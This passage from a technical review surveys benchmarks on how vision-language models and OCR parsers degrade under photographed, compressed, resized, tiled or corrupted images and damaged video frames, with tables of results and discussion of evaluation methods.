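A single index combines clean accuracy, worst-case retention and average retention by taking the cube root of their product. On charts, tables and diagrams, GPT-5.2 scored 71.8% with clean images. Its worst-case retention was 0.717, so its accuracy fell to about 51% in the worst condition. Its average retention was 0.876 and its index was 0.767.

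Cheng and colleagues conclude that structured images (charts, tables and diagrams) are much more fragile than textual ones, with worst-case retention averaging 0.676 against 0.826. Average retention differs far less, at about 0.91 and 0.94, so the fragility is concentrated in a few conditions. One of the main ones is colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers of the image three to five pixels apart. At its highest severity, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on the structured images. Image size may explain part of this, since a five-pixel shift harms a small chart more than a large scan.

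High accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict worst-case accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the best clean score on the structured images, 78.2%, but fell to about 49% in its worst condition. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.5% on the clean images and never fell below about 61%.

Cheng and colleagues chose the five corruptions after a pilot with 18 candidates, set to look about equally strong. On average, pixelation reduced the models' accuracy by 46% and glass blur by 45%, while fog reduced it by 4% and frost by 2%. Damage to the shapes of letters evidently lowers accuracy much more than haze over the page does. Cheng and colleagues left pixelation out of the main test because it soon made the characters unreadable.

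The benchmark isn't designed to imitate real damage, which usually comes in combinations. In a small extra test, pixelation and snow together lowered GPT-5.1's score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. Some other pairs lowered scores by less than the sum, so adding the results for single corruptions doesn't reliably predict their combined effect.

### Photographed pages

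Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DocPTBench*, compared 981 digital pages with photographed versions, and then with the photographed versions after a commercial service had flattened them. Their edit score averages the normalised edit distances for text, formulas, tables and reading order and multiplies the result by 100, so lower is better. These are some of the results for English pages:

| Model | Original | Photographed | Flattened |
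|---|---|---|---|
| MonkeyOCR (parser) | 14.6 | 46.4 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR (parser) | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| olmOCR2 (parser) | 16.1 | 27.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max (general) | 16.6 | 27.7 | 19.0 |
| Kimi-VL (general) | 36.5 | 69.6 | 41.1 |

Du and colleagues report average declines of 25% for specialised parsers and 18% for general models. The table suggests that these are points on the edit score, where higher is worse, rather than relative changes; MonkeyOCR's score, for example, more than tripled. Among the general models, the declines ranged from 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 33 for Kimi-VL.

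Only 400 of the test set's 1,381 images are real photographs, taken of 100 pages under four conditions. The other 981 are simulated. The published scores combine the two kinds, so readers can't tell from them whether the simulation was realistic.

Du and colleagues attribute the parsers' losses to the way many of them first divide the page into rectangles, which don't fit the text on a bent or tilted sheet. Flattening the page removed most of the losses, which supports this explanation. But DeepSeek-OCR converts the whole page directly and lost more than any other parser, so rectangles can't be the only problem. The flattening service may also do more than flatten. Its web address describes a tool for cropping and enhancing images, and GLM-4.5V scored slightly better on the flattened photographs (23.9) than on the originals (25.5), where lower is better.

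Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *TeleOCR*, likewise found that flattening alone substantially helped parsers that divide the page first. They used Wild-OmniDocBench, a set of digital pages that were printed, bent and captured under varied lighting. HunyuanOCR-1.5 outscored dots.ocr on a digital version of the benchmark, 94.7 to 90.5, but fell behind it on the captured pages, 77.6 to 81.8.

### The same page in three forms

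PureDocBench, the benchmark introduced in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, keeps real and simulated damage apart. Language models wrote 1,475 pages as web documents, including invoices, contracts and medical records. The source code supplies the correct text, and because the pages are new, models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each page comes in three forms:

- a clean image
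- a digitally degraded copy that imitates, for example, a fax, an old photocopy or heavy compression
- a recaptured copy, which may be a phone photograph of a printout or screen, or a screenshot compressed by social media

The benchmark's latest version covers 58 models released up to September 2026. In October, *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a parser from Alibaba that averaged 82.3 points across the three forms, higher than any of the 58.

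| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvisOCR3 | 85.9 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
| OvisOCR2 | 81.5 | 77.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Average of the 58 earlier models | 68.8 | 65.5 | 57.2 |

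Any statement about how badly parsers handle photographs goes out of date within months. OvisOCR2, released in July 2026, scored 15.04 points lower on recaptured pages than on clean ones. Three months later, its successor lost 7.84 points. On MDPBench, a set of digital and photographed pages in 17 language categories, the gap between the two kinds of page also shrank, from 19.6 points to 5.6.

Recapture lowered scores by an average of 9.3 points for general models, 14.2 for parsers that work in several stages, and 13.0 for parsers that convert the page in one step. This agrees with Du and colleagues' result, although OvisOCR3 is a one-step parser with only 0.8 billion parameters.

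### How well simulation predicts real photographs

PureDocBench allows the most direct comparison of simulated and real damage, because it contains the same pages in clean, digitally damaged and recaptured form. Simulated damage lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points and recapture by 11.6, so the simulated loss was less than a third of the real one. The simulation used a moderate setting, and a harsher one might match the average loss from recapture better.

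Tests on simulated damage rank models fairly well, but they add little to what tests on clean pages already predict. Across the 58 models, published scores on recaptured pages correlate at 0.95 with scores on simulated damage and at 0.93 with scores on clean pages.

Simulated damage is less useful for predicting which models will lose the most points on recaptured pages. The correlation between points lost to simulation and points lost to recapture is only 0.56, and that is probably somewhat too high because both losses are measured from the same clean score. TeleOCR ranked first on clean pages and second on simulated damage, but eighth on recaptured pages.

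Claude Opus 5's score dropped more on simulated pages than on recaptured ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on recaptured pages than on clean ones. A recaptured page can't contain more information than its original, so Gemini's gain probably comes from something other than legibility, such as the way its software resized the images or formatted the output. Simulated damage can show which kinds of damage lower a model's score, but estimating how the model will do on users' photographs requires testing it on real photographs.

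### Parsers trained on damaged pages

OvisOCR3 was trained on about 72 million examples, including photographed and artificially degraded documents. A later stage added difficult cases, such as photographed pages in many languages. The model then learned from five larger teacher models and from rewards for correct output. The starting model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, scores 60.8 on clean PureDocBench pages and 47.9 on recaptured ones. Training added 25 points on clean pages and 30 on recaptured pages, and the photographed and degraded examples can account for only part of that improvement.

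Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeVisDoc*, made damaged copies of documents by adding defects in a physically plausible order. A photographed photocopy, for instance, gets paper and ink defects first, then the copier's, then the camera's. They kept a damaged copy with its full transcript only if all the transcribed text was still readable. Otherwise they rejected it or cropped it to what could be seen.

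WeVisDoc mostly improved general accuracy. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 9.5 points higher than the Qwen3-VL model of the same size on recaptured pages and 7.6 points higher on clean ones, which narrowed the gap between clean and recaptured pages from 12.4 points to 10.5. With the 2-billion-parameter version, the gap widened slightly, from 12.3 points to 13.4.

In WeVisDoc's second training stage, Yu and colleagues identified groups of pages on which the model still made errors and added examples of them to the training data. This raised the larger model's score on recaptured pages by 4.03 points, a larger gain than on clean pages. The stage updated the language model but kept the image encoder fixed, so the gain must come from better use of the same image vectors. Yu and colleagues note that the stage combined several changes and that their results can't separate the effects of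 each.

TeleOCR deals with bent pages more directly. It learned to trace the curved border of each text region instead of drawing a rectangle, using 2 million synthetic camera-style samples and about 120,000 further pages with added distortion, shadow and blur. It had the best score in Cai and colleagues' comparison on Wild-OmniDocBench, 88.5. On PureDocBench, however, recapture lowered its score by 18.1 points, well above the average drop, so tracing curved text evidently doesn't solve every problem in that benchmark's recaptures.

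### Compressed screenshots

In one PureDocBench example, a model misread a subscription price of $99–499 per month as $39–$99 in a compressed screenshot. The same model copied the price correctly from the clean version, which suggests that the error came from compression or the resizing that often accompanies it. PureDocBench pools screenshots with phone photographs in its scores, so the frequency of such errors in screenshots is unknown. OCR-Robust contains 30 screenshots, but compression is not among its five corruptions.

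The reassuring JPEG results in *VLM-RobustBench* may not apply to reading text, because they mostly concern the general content of pictures. JPEG works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards the finest detail in each one first. An object in a photograph covers many blocks, while a small digit may cover only one or two.

### Text that nobody can read

Two annotators judged 83 of PureDocBench's 1,475 recaptured images (5.6%) too poor to check the text reliably. Most were long pages shrunk to fit in one image. The text lost this way included emergency contacts and a high-voltage warning. Excluding the 83 images raised scores on the recaptured images by 2.3 points on average and hardly changed the rankings.

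A parser should leave such text out or mark it as illegible. The scores don't show how often models invented something instead, and edit distance actually favours invention. Suppose the number in "Total 4815" is illegible apart from its first digit:

| Output | Edits needed | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Total 4296 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Total | 5 | 0.50 |
| Total [illegible] | 11 | 0.65 |

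The invented number gets the best score and the warning gets the worst. Training can create the same incentive, because OvisOCR3 and TeleOCR both use one minus normalised edit distance as a reward for text. This reward does no harm on readable pages, because the correct text always scores best.

Some training methods discourage models from inventing text. OvisOCR3's training reduces the reward when the model fills in a form field that is empty on the page. WeVisDoc's readability rule avoids teaching a model to write words it can't see, but a model trained only on readable text gets no practice in labeling text as unreadable. Measuring how much text models invent would require a benchmark that marks the illegible regions of each page and counts the words models write there.

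### Errors carried into search and answers

Many companies use language models to answer questions about their own documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software converts the documents to text, finds the passages that best match a question and gives them to the model. An error in that text can keep the software from finding the right passage or give the model a wrong fact.

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, tested this with 570 difficult documents from industry. With perfect transcripts, 89.8% of the answers were right. With OCR output the figure was 73.5%. The damage depended on the type of document:

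| Type of document | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning carried by text style, such as strikethrough | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Tables split across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very long pages | 23.6% | 42.6% |

The first row includes a contract in which someone had crossed out "ninety (90)" days and replaced it with "sixty (60)". The transcript contained every character but lost the crossing-out, so it read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the language model attributed this to a drafting error. For documents of this type, using the PaddleOCR-VL parser reduced the share of relevant evidence found by the search by 11 points, but answer accuracy fell by 41 points. On very long and very wide pages, both fell by about 20 points, which suggests that the search itself had failed.

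Sun and colleagues argue that the language model compensates for scattered character errors, as on watermarked pages, as long as the document's structure survives. That is plausible for ordinary prose, but the model has nothing to correct a misread account number with. The two columns also measure different things, and a question usually concerns only a small part of a document, so many answers may be right only because the errors were elsewhere. The documents are difficult by nature and don't come in graded levels of damage, so the results don't show how much blur a search system can tolerate.

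In these tests, GPT-5's accuracy was 52.9% when it answered from images of the retrieved pages, about 20 points lower than when it used the imperfect transcripts.

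## How resizing and tiling alter what the model receives

Software resizes most large images before the encoder processes them, so a sharp image can reach the model blurred or cut into pieces. The user usually gets no warning. How much detail survives depends on which of three schemes the model uses and on the limits its provider sets.

### One screenshot under three schemes

The oldest scheme resizes every image to one fixed size. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes a 336 × 336 pixel image, so a 3,000 × 2,000 pixel screenshot shrinks to 11.2% of its original width. Letters 20 pixels high end up about 2 pixels high, too small to tell an "e" from an "o". Each 14-pixel patch covers a 125-pixel square of the original, which can hold parts of several lines of text.

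The screenshot isn't square, so the software also has to pad, crop or stretch it. Padding adds blank space and produces the 2-pixel letters described above. Cropping the sides leaves letters just over 3 pixels high but discards a third of the screen. Stretching keeps the whole screen, with letters as high as in the cropped version, but makes every letter a third too narrow.

Tiled models cut a larger version of the image into squares and encode each one separately. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) describes a method that picks a grid of up to 12 tiles to match the image's shape and resizes the image to fill it. Each tile is 512 pixels wide and becomes 256 visual tokens, and a thumbnail of the whole image adds 256 more. A 3 × 2 grid matches the screenshot's shape exactly, so the screenshot shrinks to 1,536 × 1,024 pixels. The six tiles and the thumbnail take 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens.

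Native-resolution models keep the image's own size and shape, so the number of tokens grows with its area. Developers limit the cost by capping pixels or tokens, and an image above the cap still shrinks. Commercial providers publish similar rules without describing the models behind them. Anthropic's *Vision*, a documentation page, counts one token per 28 × 28 pixels for Claude, while OpenAI counts patches of 32 × 32 pixels and bills 1.2 tokens for each. Applied to the screenshot, the published rules give these results:

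| Model | Size received | Letter height | Visual tokens or patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (fixed) | 336 × 224, plus padding | 2 pixels | 576 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 VL (tiled) | 1,536 × 1,024, plus thumbnail | 10 pixels | 1,792 |
| Claude, standard limit | 1,344 × 896 | 9 pixels | 1,536 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,352 × 1,568 | 16 pixels | 4,704 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 3,000 × 2,000 | 20 pixels | 5,922 |

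Most of the difference in token counts comes from resolution. At 1,536 × 1,024 pixels, a native scheme with 32-pixel tokens would use 1,536 of them, the same number as the six tiles without the thumbnail.

### Limits at the large providers

The default limits differ between providers and between versions of the same model:

| Models | Default limit | Larger images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens | shrunk |
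| Earlier Claude models | 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1,568 tokens | shrunk |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30,000 patches | rejected |
| GPT-5.5 | 6,000 pixels on the long side and 10,000 patches | shrunk |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,048 pixels on the long side and 2,500 patches | shrunk |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,120 tokens | shrunk |

The Gemini limit comes from *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), which checked the rules of four services against the token counts the services reported. Google doesn't publish how many pixels a Gemini token covers. Vohra and Xu estimate, based on the smallest text the model could read, that Gemini keeps about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side.

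Developers can change some of these limits, but the names of the settings don't reliably indicate how much image detail the model receives. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's "low" detail setting allows 6,144 patches and "high" allows only 2,500. For GPT-6 Astra, "low" fits the image within 512 × 512 pixels. An image rejected at one setting can also be accepted at a lower one. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 image that GPT-5.6 rejects at full detail but accepts at "high", after shrinking it to 2,500 patches.

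Setting image detail to low can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, tested this in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, using the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro's vision version, in which the question itself is part of the image. GPT-5.5 scored 65.2% at low detail and 79.0% at the default, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost only 2.2 points at low detail. For GPT-5.5, low detail was also more expensive, at 5.1 cents a question against 4.5, because the model wrote more reasoning.

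### How small a detail can be

Vohra and Xu measured the effect of these limits by printing random five-character codes at ten sizes on plain backgrounds and recording the letter height at which each model read half of the codes. On a background 1,024 pixels wide, which needed little or no shrinking for any service, that height was 6 pixels or less for every model. On a background 8,000 pixels wide, it was 12.0 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 13.2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

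To test whether resizing was the cause, they ran the Claude models under both of Anthropic's limits. The newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side on the largest backgrounds, so if resizing was the cause, letters should need to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. On the 8,000-pixel background, the ratio was 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4,096-pixel background, it was only about 1.55 for both, so resizing explains most of the loss but perhaps not all.

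Models need far less resolution to answer questions about a whole scene than to read text. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,200 questions, with the images shrunk to 12 sizes from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the long side. Based on lines fitted to the results, accuracy rose over that range by about 2 points for coarse perception and 46 points for reading text. Gains also level off as resolution increases. In *LENS* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.5% at 640 pixels and 48.1% at 1,280, and many models gained little or nothing at higher resolutions.

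These are some of the overall results from Res-Bench:

| Model | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (native) | 36.2% | 53.2% | 59.9% |
| Kimi-VL (native) | 36.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 (tiled) | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.5% |
| InternVL2.5 (tiled) | 40.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (tiled) | 42.0% | 51.5% | 53.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that native models reach higher accuracy but are less robust to changes in resolution. Their measure of instability adds up every change in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, including improvements, so a model can get a worse score for using extra detail. MiniCPM-o's accuracy rose or held steady at every step, yet it got a worse score than LLaVA-OneVision, whose accuracy rose half as much.

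The weakness of native models on tiny images seems more likely to be real. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) also found that as images shrank, accuracy fell more gradually for Llama 3.2, which it describes as fixed-resolution, than for Qwen2.5-VL, a native model. One likely reason is that a native model gives a tiny image very few tokens, while the other schemes enlarge it first.

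Adding tokens without adding real detail improves accuracy only a little. When Li and colleagues padded 448-pixel images with blank space to make them 896 pixels wide, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Enlarging the images with software that invents plausible detail raised it by 2.6 points, and using real 896-pixel images raised it by 6.6.

### Whole images against tiles

Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLaVA-UHD v4*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the encoder received the whole image or tiles with a thumbnail. The language model received the same number of tokens either way. The tiled models scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher on average over eight benchmarks, and 3.6 to 5.5 points higher on OCRBench, a test of reading text. Tiling also scored more than a point higher with an encoder pretrained on whole images of varying size.

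Part of such an advantage can come from the resizing that precedes the cutting. NVIDIA's Nemotron team trained three versions of its model:

| Benchmark | Tiles | Native size | Whole image, resized as for tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| OCRBench-V2, English | 61.4 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| OCRBench-V2, Chinese | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 |

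The team noticed that its tiling software sometimes greatly enlarges small images to fill the grid. Enlarging these images without cutting them into tiles recovered the loss on OCRBench but not on the English part of OCRBench-V2. The two schemes' averages are nearly equal, so neither is generally better. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) found native resolution clearly ahead on documents and other high-resolution images, but its tiled model ran an encoder built for varying image sizes at one fixed size, which may have put tiling at a disadvantage.

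Users can also tile images themselves. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They sent each photo whole, then as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles. In a third version, the two-step zoom, the model first named the region it needed and then received a crop of it from the original photo.

| Model | Whole photo | Overview and tiles | Two-step zoom |
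|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored low on whole photos mostly because OpenAI's service rejected 215 of them, and rejections counted as wrong answers. The model scored 79.0% on the rest. For Claude, tiles do more than undo the shrinkage. On the 304 questions whose photos Claude received at full size, tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet, perhaps because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo.

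The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles. Another way to save tokens with Claude is to send the whole photo and use tiles only if the reply expresses uncertainty, which came within 1.4 points of always tiling. This works less well with Gemini. When tiling led to the right answer and the whole photo didn't, 43% to 48% of the Gemini models' answers to the whole photo were wrong and confident, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude.

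### Objects cut at tile borders

In the tiled version of the screenshot, the vertical cuts fall 1,000 and 2,000 pixels from the left. A price of $1,499 that straddles a cut could become "$1,4" in one tile and "99" in the next. The encoder processes the tiles separately, so only the language model can join the two parts. The thumbnail shows how larger objects fit together, but its letters are only about 3 pixels high, which is too small to read.

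*Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence of this drawback. Cutting images into 2 × 2 tiles raised accuracy on ScienceQA's image questions from 71.3% to 73.5%, but on TextVQA, where the relevant words can lie in different tiles, every tiled version did worse than the untiled model. In a test of invented objects, 3 × 3 tiles without a view of the whole image did poorly. Splitting objects across tiles also makes it hard to tell what kind of error a model has made, so *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) tests spatial perception on synthetic shapes laid out to fit the tiles.

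Overlapping the tiles reduces the problem of objects being split between them, but it uses more tokens. Vohra and Xu overlapped theirs by a tenth, enough to keep most small objects whole in at least one tile.

### Unusual shapes and enlarged images

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, changed the size and shape of images without changing their content. They measured how many of the questions each model had originally answered correctly it still got right, averaged over images up to six times the original size. Pixtral-12B kept 71% of its correct answers when blank space was added in both directions, but only 52% when it was added in one direction, which turns the image into a long strip. The strips needed fewer tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference. Schild and de Melo attribute it to the way models encode position, because training on images of ordinary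 shapes may not prepare them for long strips.

Enlarging images by simple interpolation affected Pixtral much less, and the model kept 89% of its correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B kept only 68%, which makes the large upsampling losses in *VLM-RobustBench* more believable for that model.

Schild and de Melo also argue that only a small share of errors reflect a real inability to reason. Llama 3.2 got 38.7% of all questions wrong on the original image but right on at least one altered version. Luck could produce much of that, since a model that guessed ten times among four options would be right at least once on 94% of questions.

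### Resampling filters

Shrinking the screenshot from 3,000 to 336 pixels replaces each block of about 9 × 9 pixels with a single pixel, whose value depends on the resampling filter. Nearest-neighbour keeps one pixel from the block and discards the other 80, so a thin stroke may be kept or lost depending on where it falls. Bilinear and bicubic filters blend a few neighbouring pixels, or the whole block when anti-aliasing is on. Lanczos also blends many pixels and keeps edges sharper, but sometimes adds faint halos.

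Fine stripes show why anti-aliasing matters. If a row of pixels alternates between black (0) and white (255), keeping every second pixel gives solid black or solid white, depending on where the software starts. Averaging each pair gives an even grey of 127.5. Both methods lose the stripes, but averaging preserves the row's average brightness.

Resizing can also completely erase the difference between two images. For example, adding 10 to one pixel and subtracting 10 from its neighbour leaves their average unchanged. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) used more elaborate patterns of this kind to build pairs of different images that became bit-for-bit identical after resizing in two common software libraries. No model could tell the resized images apart. Which pairs matched depended on the resizing filter and on anti-aliasing.

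The resizing filter that best preserves an image doesn't always give the best accuracy. On photographs of eyelids, *OPTED* (2026) found that Lanczos left less than a third of the squared error of nearest-neighbour. But in *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025), nearest-neighbour gave the highest accuracy, 81.6%, against 80.6% for Lanczos and 79.1% for bicubic. Those images were measurements drawn as grey pixels, and smoothing them can alter the data, so the ranking may not hold for photographs.

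### Resolution as a confound in corruption tests

Resizing can remove a corruption before the model receives the image. Suppose the 3,000-pixel screenshot has random noise with a standard deviation of 40 on the 0–255 scale. Averaging blocks of 9 × 9 pixels reduces that to about 4.5, which is hard to see, and shrinks a blur with a radius of 2 pixels to about 0.2. A fixed-size model would therefore lose almost no accuracy to either corruption, but only because it couldn't read the letters even in the clean image. A native model can read the clean letters but receives the full noise and blur, so its score would fall further, even if it still read more of the corrupted text than the fixed-size model read of the clean text.

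The effect of a corruption also depends on the size of the test image. A 2-pixel blur that disappears from a large screenshot can ruin a thumbnail, so "severity 3" may represent quite different levels of damage in two datasets. Some studies also resize every image in advance. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026), which tests models on driving scenes, first shrinks every image to fit within 800 × 600 pixels. For a 1,920 × 1,080 camera frame, that would remove more than half of any fine random noise.

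Comparing models with different resizing or tiling schemes doesn't isolate the effect of the scheme, because the models differ in other ways too. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* predicted that a model with variable resolution would withstand blur better than one with a fixed size. Blur reduced the performance of its two models equally, but they also differed in size and numerical precision, so the result doesn't settle the question. A cleaner test would run one model at several resolutions, with a clean and a corrupted copy of each image at each resolution. Adding the corruption before resizing measures how the whole system handles a bad camera image, while adding it afterwards measures how the model itself handles the damage it receives.

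## Video models given damaged or missing frames

Video models shrink their input, as image models do, but they also discard most of the frames. A multimodal language model samples frames from the video and converts each to visual tokens, kept in time order. Anything that happens between two sampled frames is lost, even if the footage is undamaged.

### How much footage the model receives

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the sampling rules of the models tested. The table applies some of these rules to a one-minute clip of 1,800 frames. The last column assumes evenly spaced samples and an event at a random moment.

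| Model | Rule | Frames sampled | Chance of catching a half-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models | 2 a second, up to 768 | 120 | 100% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 1 a second, up to 64 | 60 | 50% |
| Gemma 4, InternVL3.5 | 32 in total | 32 | 27% |
| VITA-1.5 | 1 a second, up to 16 | 16 | 13% |

Sampling more frames can lower the resolution of each one. The Qwen models were limited to about 25 million pixels per video, or about 610 × 343 pixels for each of the 120 frames. A ten-minute video reaches the limit of 768 frames, which shrinks each frame to about 241 × 136 pixels.

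*Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) points out that a model that never received the right frame can look like one that failed to understand it. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two failures with 1,000 questions about brief events, most of which lasted a second or less. Increasing the sampling rate from 1 to 5 frames a second raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 26.9% to 38.3%, but Qwen3.5-27B gained less than a percentage point.

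Two annotators then checked the frames that open models received at 8 frames per second. For each model, they judged the frames sufficient to answer at least 278 of 300 questions, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. People scored 84% on a sample of the benchmark. Sparse sampling therefore explains a good part of Gemini's errors at the low frame rate, but the open models mostly fail even when they have the frames they need.

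### Damage within frames and damage in time

Noise, blur and compression damage the picture within each frame, while dropping, freezing, repeating or shuffling frames disrupts the sequence, even if every remaining frame is sharp.

Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations*, compared both kinds early on. Their five models did text-to-video retrieval, which means finding the clip that matches a caption. The study used 18 kinds of visual damage at five severities, along with 35 changes to the captions, and found that damaging the video generally did more harm than altering the text. These are the shares of clean performance that four models kept without training on the target dataset:

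| Model | Noise | Blur | Damage in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 81% | 79% | 103% |
| UniVL | 27% | 61% | 96% |
| VideoClip | 22% | 61% | 95% |
| MIL-NCE | 24% | 59% | 88% |

Noise reduced the performance of three of the models by about three-quarters, while slowing, reversing, shuffling or freezing the video had little effect. Schiappa and colleagues concluded that the models rely more on scenes and objects than on motion. The captions may also have let the models ignore motion, since one frame of a girl on a balance beam is enough to match "a little girl does gymnastics".

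A bad network connection can both damage video frames and lose them entirely. *Lost in Transmission* (2022) explains that H.264, a widely used video format, stores a few frames, called keyframes, as complete pictures and the rest as differences from earlier frames. If a 30-frame-a-second video has a keyframe every two seconds, an error in a keyframe can spoil up to 60 frames, while an error just before the next keyframe may spoil only one. The resulting smears move with the objects in the scene.

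Adding noise to the pixels doesn't reproduce transmission errors because, as *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling* (2026) argues, these errors damage the compressed bytes. Tests that damage the bytes can still leave out the worst cases. *Bitstream-Corrupted Video Recovery* (2023) did not corrupt the headers, because errors there can remove whole runs of frames or make the video unplayable.

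### What recent benchmarks found

GRAPE-Bench is the most detailed test of damage within frames. He et al. asked 23 open models 32,523 multiple-choice questions about clean videos and damaged copies of them. They applied 12 kinds of damage, each at one fixed strength. The table gives average results for eight of these kinds. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the last column gives the loss as a share of the part of the clean score above 25%.

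| Damage | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Share of margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared glass | 80.8% | 20.1 | 36% |
| Defocus | 81.6% | 14.1 | 25% |
| Low bitrate | 80.6% | 11.0 | 20% |
| Underexposure | 80.7% | 9.6 | 17% |
| Snow (driving videos) | 70.9% | 9.5 | 21% |
| Motion blur | 80.6% | 7.1 | 13% |
| Overexposure | 81.6% | 5.7 | 10% |
| Bit errors in the compressed file | 80.7% | 4.4 | 8% |

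Smeared glass reduced accuracy the most for every model. Accuracy fell by 27.1 points on the simplest questions, such as whether an object is present, and by 14.0 on the hardest, where it had less room to fall. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Averaged over all the questions, the loss was 10.4 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, 11.3 for the next size up and 7.9 for the largest.

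Results in simulated weather did not reliably predict which model did best on real bad-weather footage. Gemma 4 31B beat NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 32B by 3 to 7 points in simulated rain, snow, fog and darkness, but trailed it by 5 to 7 points on real driving videos in the same conditions. The real videos have different scenes and questions, and there are no clean versions for comparison, so the reversal may have little to do with weather.

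*Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) criticises the usual practice of damaging each frame separately because this ignores how real disturbances develop over time. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) instead used 12 disturbances, such as rain and passing obstacles, that stay consistent from frame to frame. Accuracy fell by 11% to 17% for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, and by up to 35% for open models. Many of the videos come from moving cameras. In one example, fog led Qwen2.5-VL to choose a right turn when it should have gone straight.

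*INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 16 frames per video, with a no-video baseline, and measured how many originally right answers stayed right after damage. These results are for questions about what the video shows. The last column covers only questions that depend on the order of events.

| Model | Accuracy without video | Accuracy with video | Right answers kept under noise | Right answers kept under motion blur | Right answers lost when frames were shuffled |
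|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.5% | 78.4% | 86% | 89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.5% | 68.7% | 80% | 85% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 28.7% | 60.2% | 84% | 82% | 25% |
| PLLaVA-13B | 28.5% | 45.8% | 81% | 70% | 1% |

PLLaVA kept about the same share of its correct answers under noise as GPT-5.1 did, but the video had raised its accuracy by only 17 points, compared with 38 for GPT-5.1. The share of answers kept therefore means little without knowing how much the video helped the model in the first place. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* found that several of 11 models gave nearly the same output for real videos and random noise when the prompt made assertive claims.

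The damage in Yang and colleagues' test rarely hid the answer: in a sample of videos with noise, blur or compression, people judged at least 98.5% still answerable. The compression results need checking, because each of the 14 models has the same score, to three decimals, on two different sets of questions.

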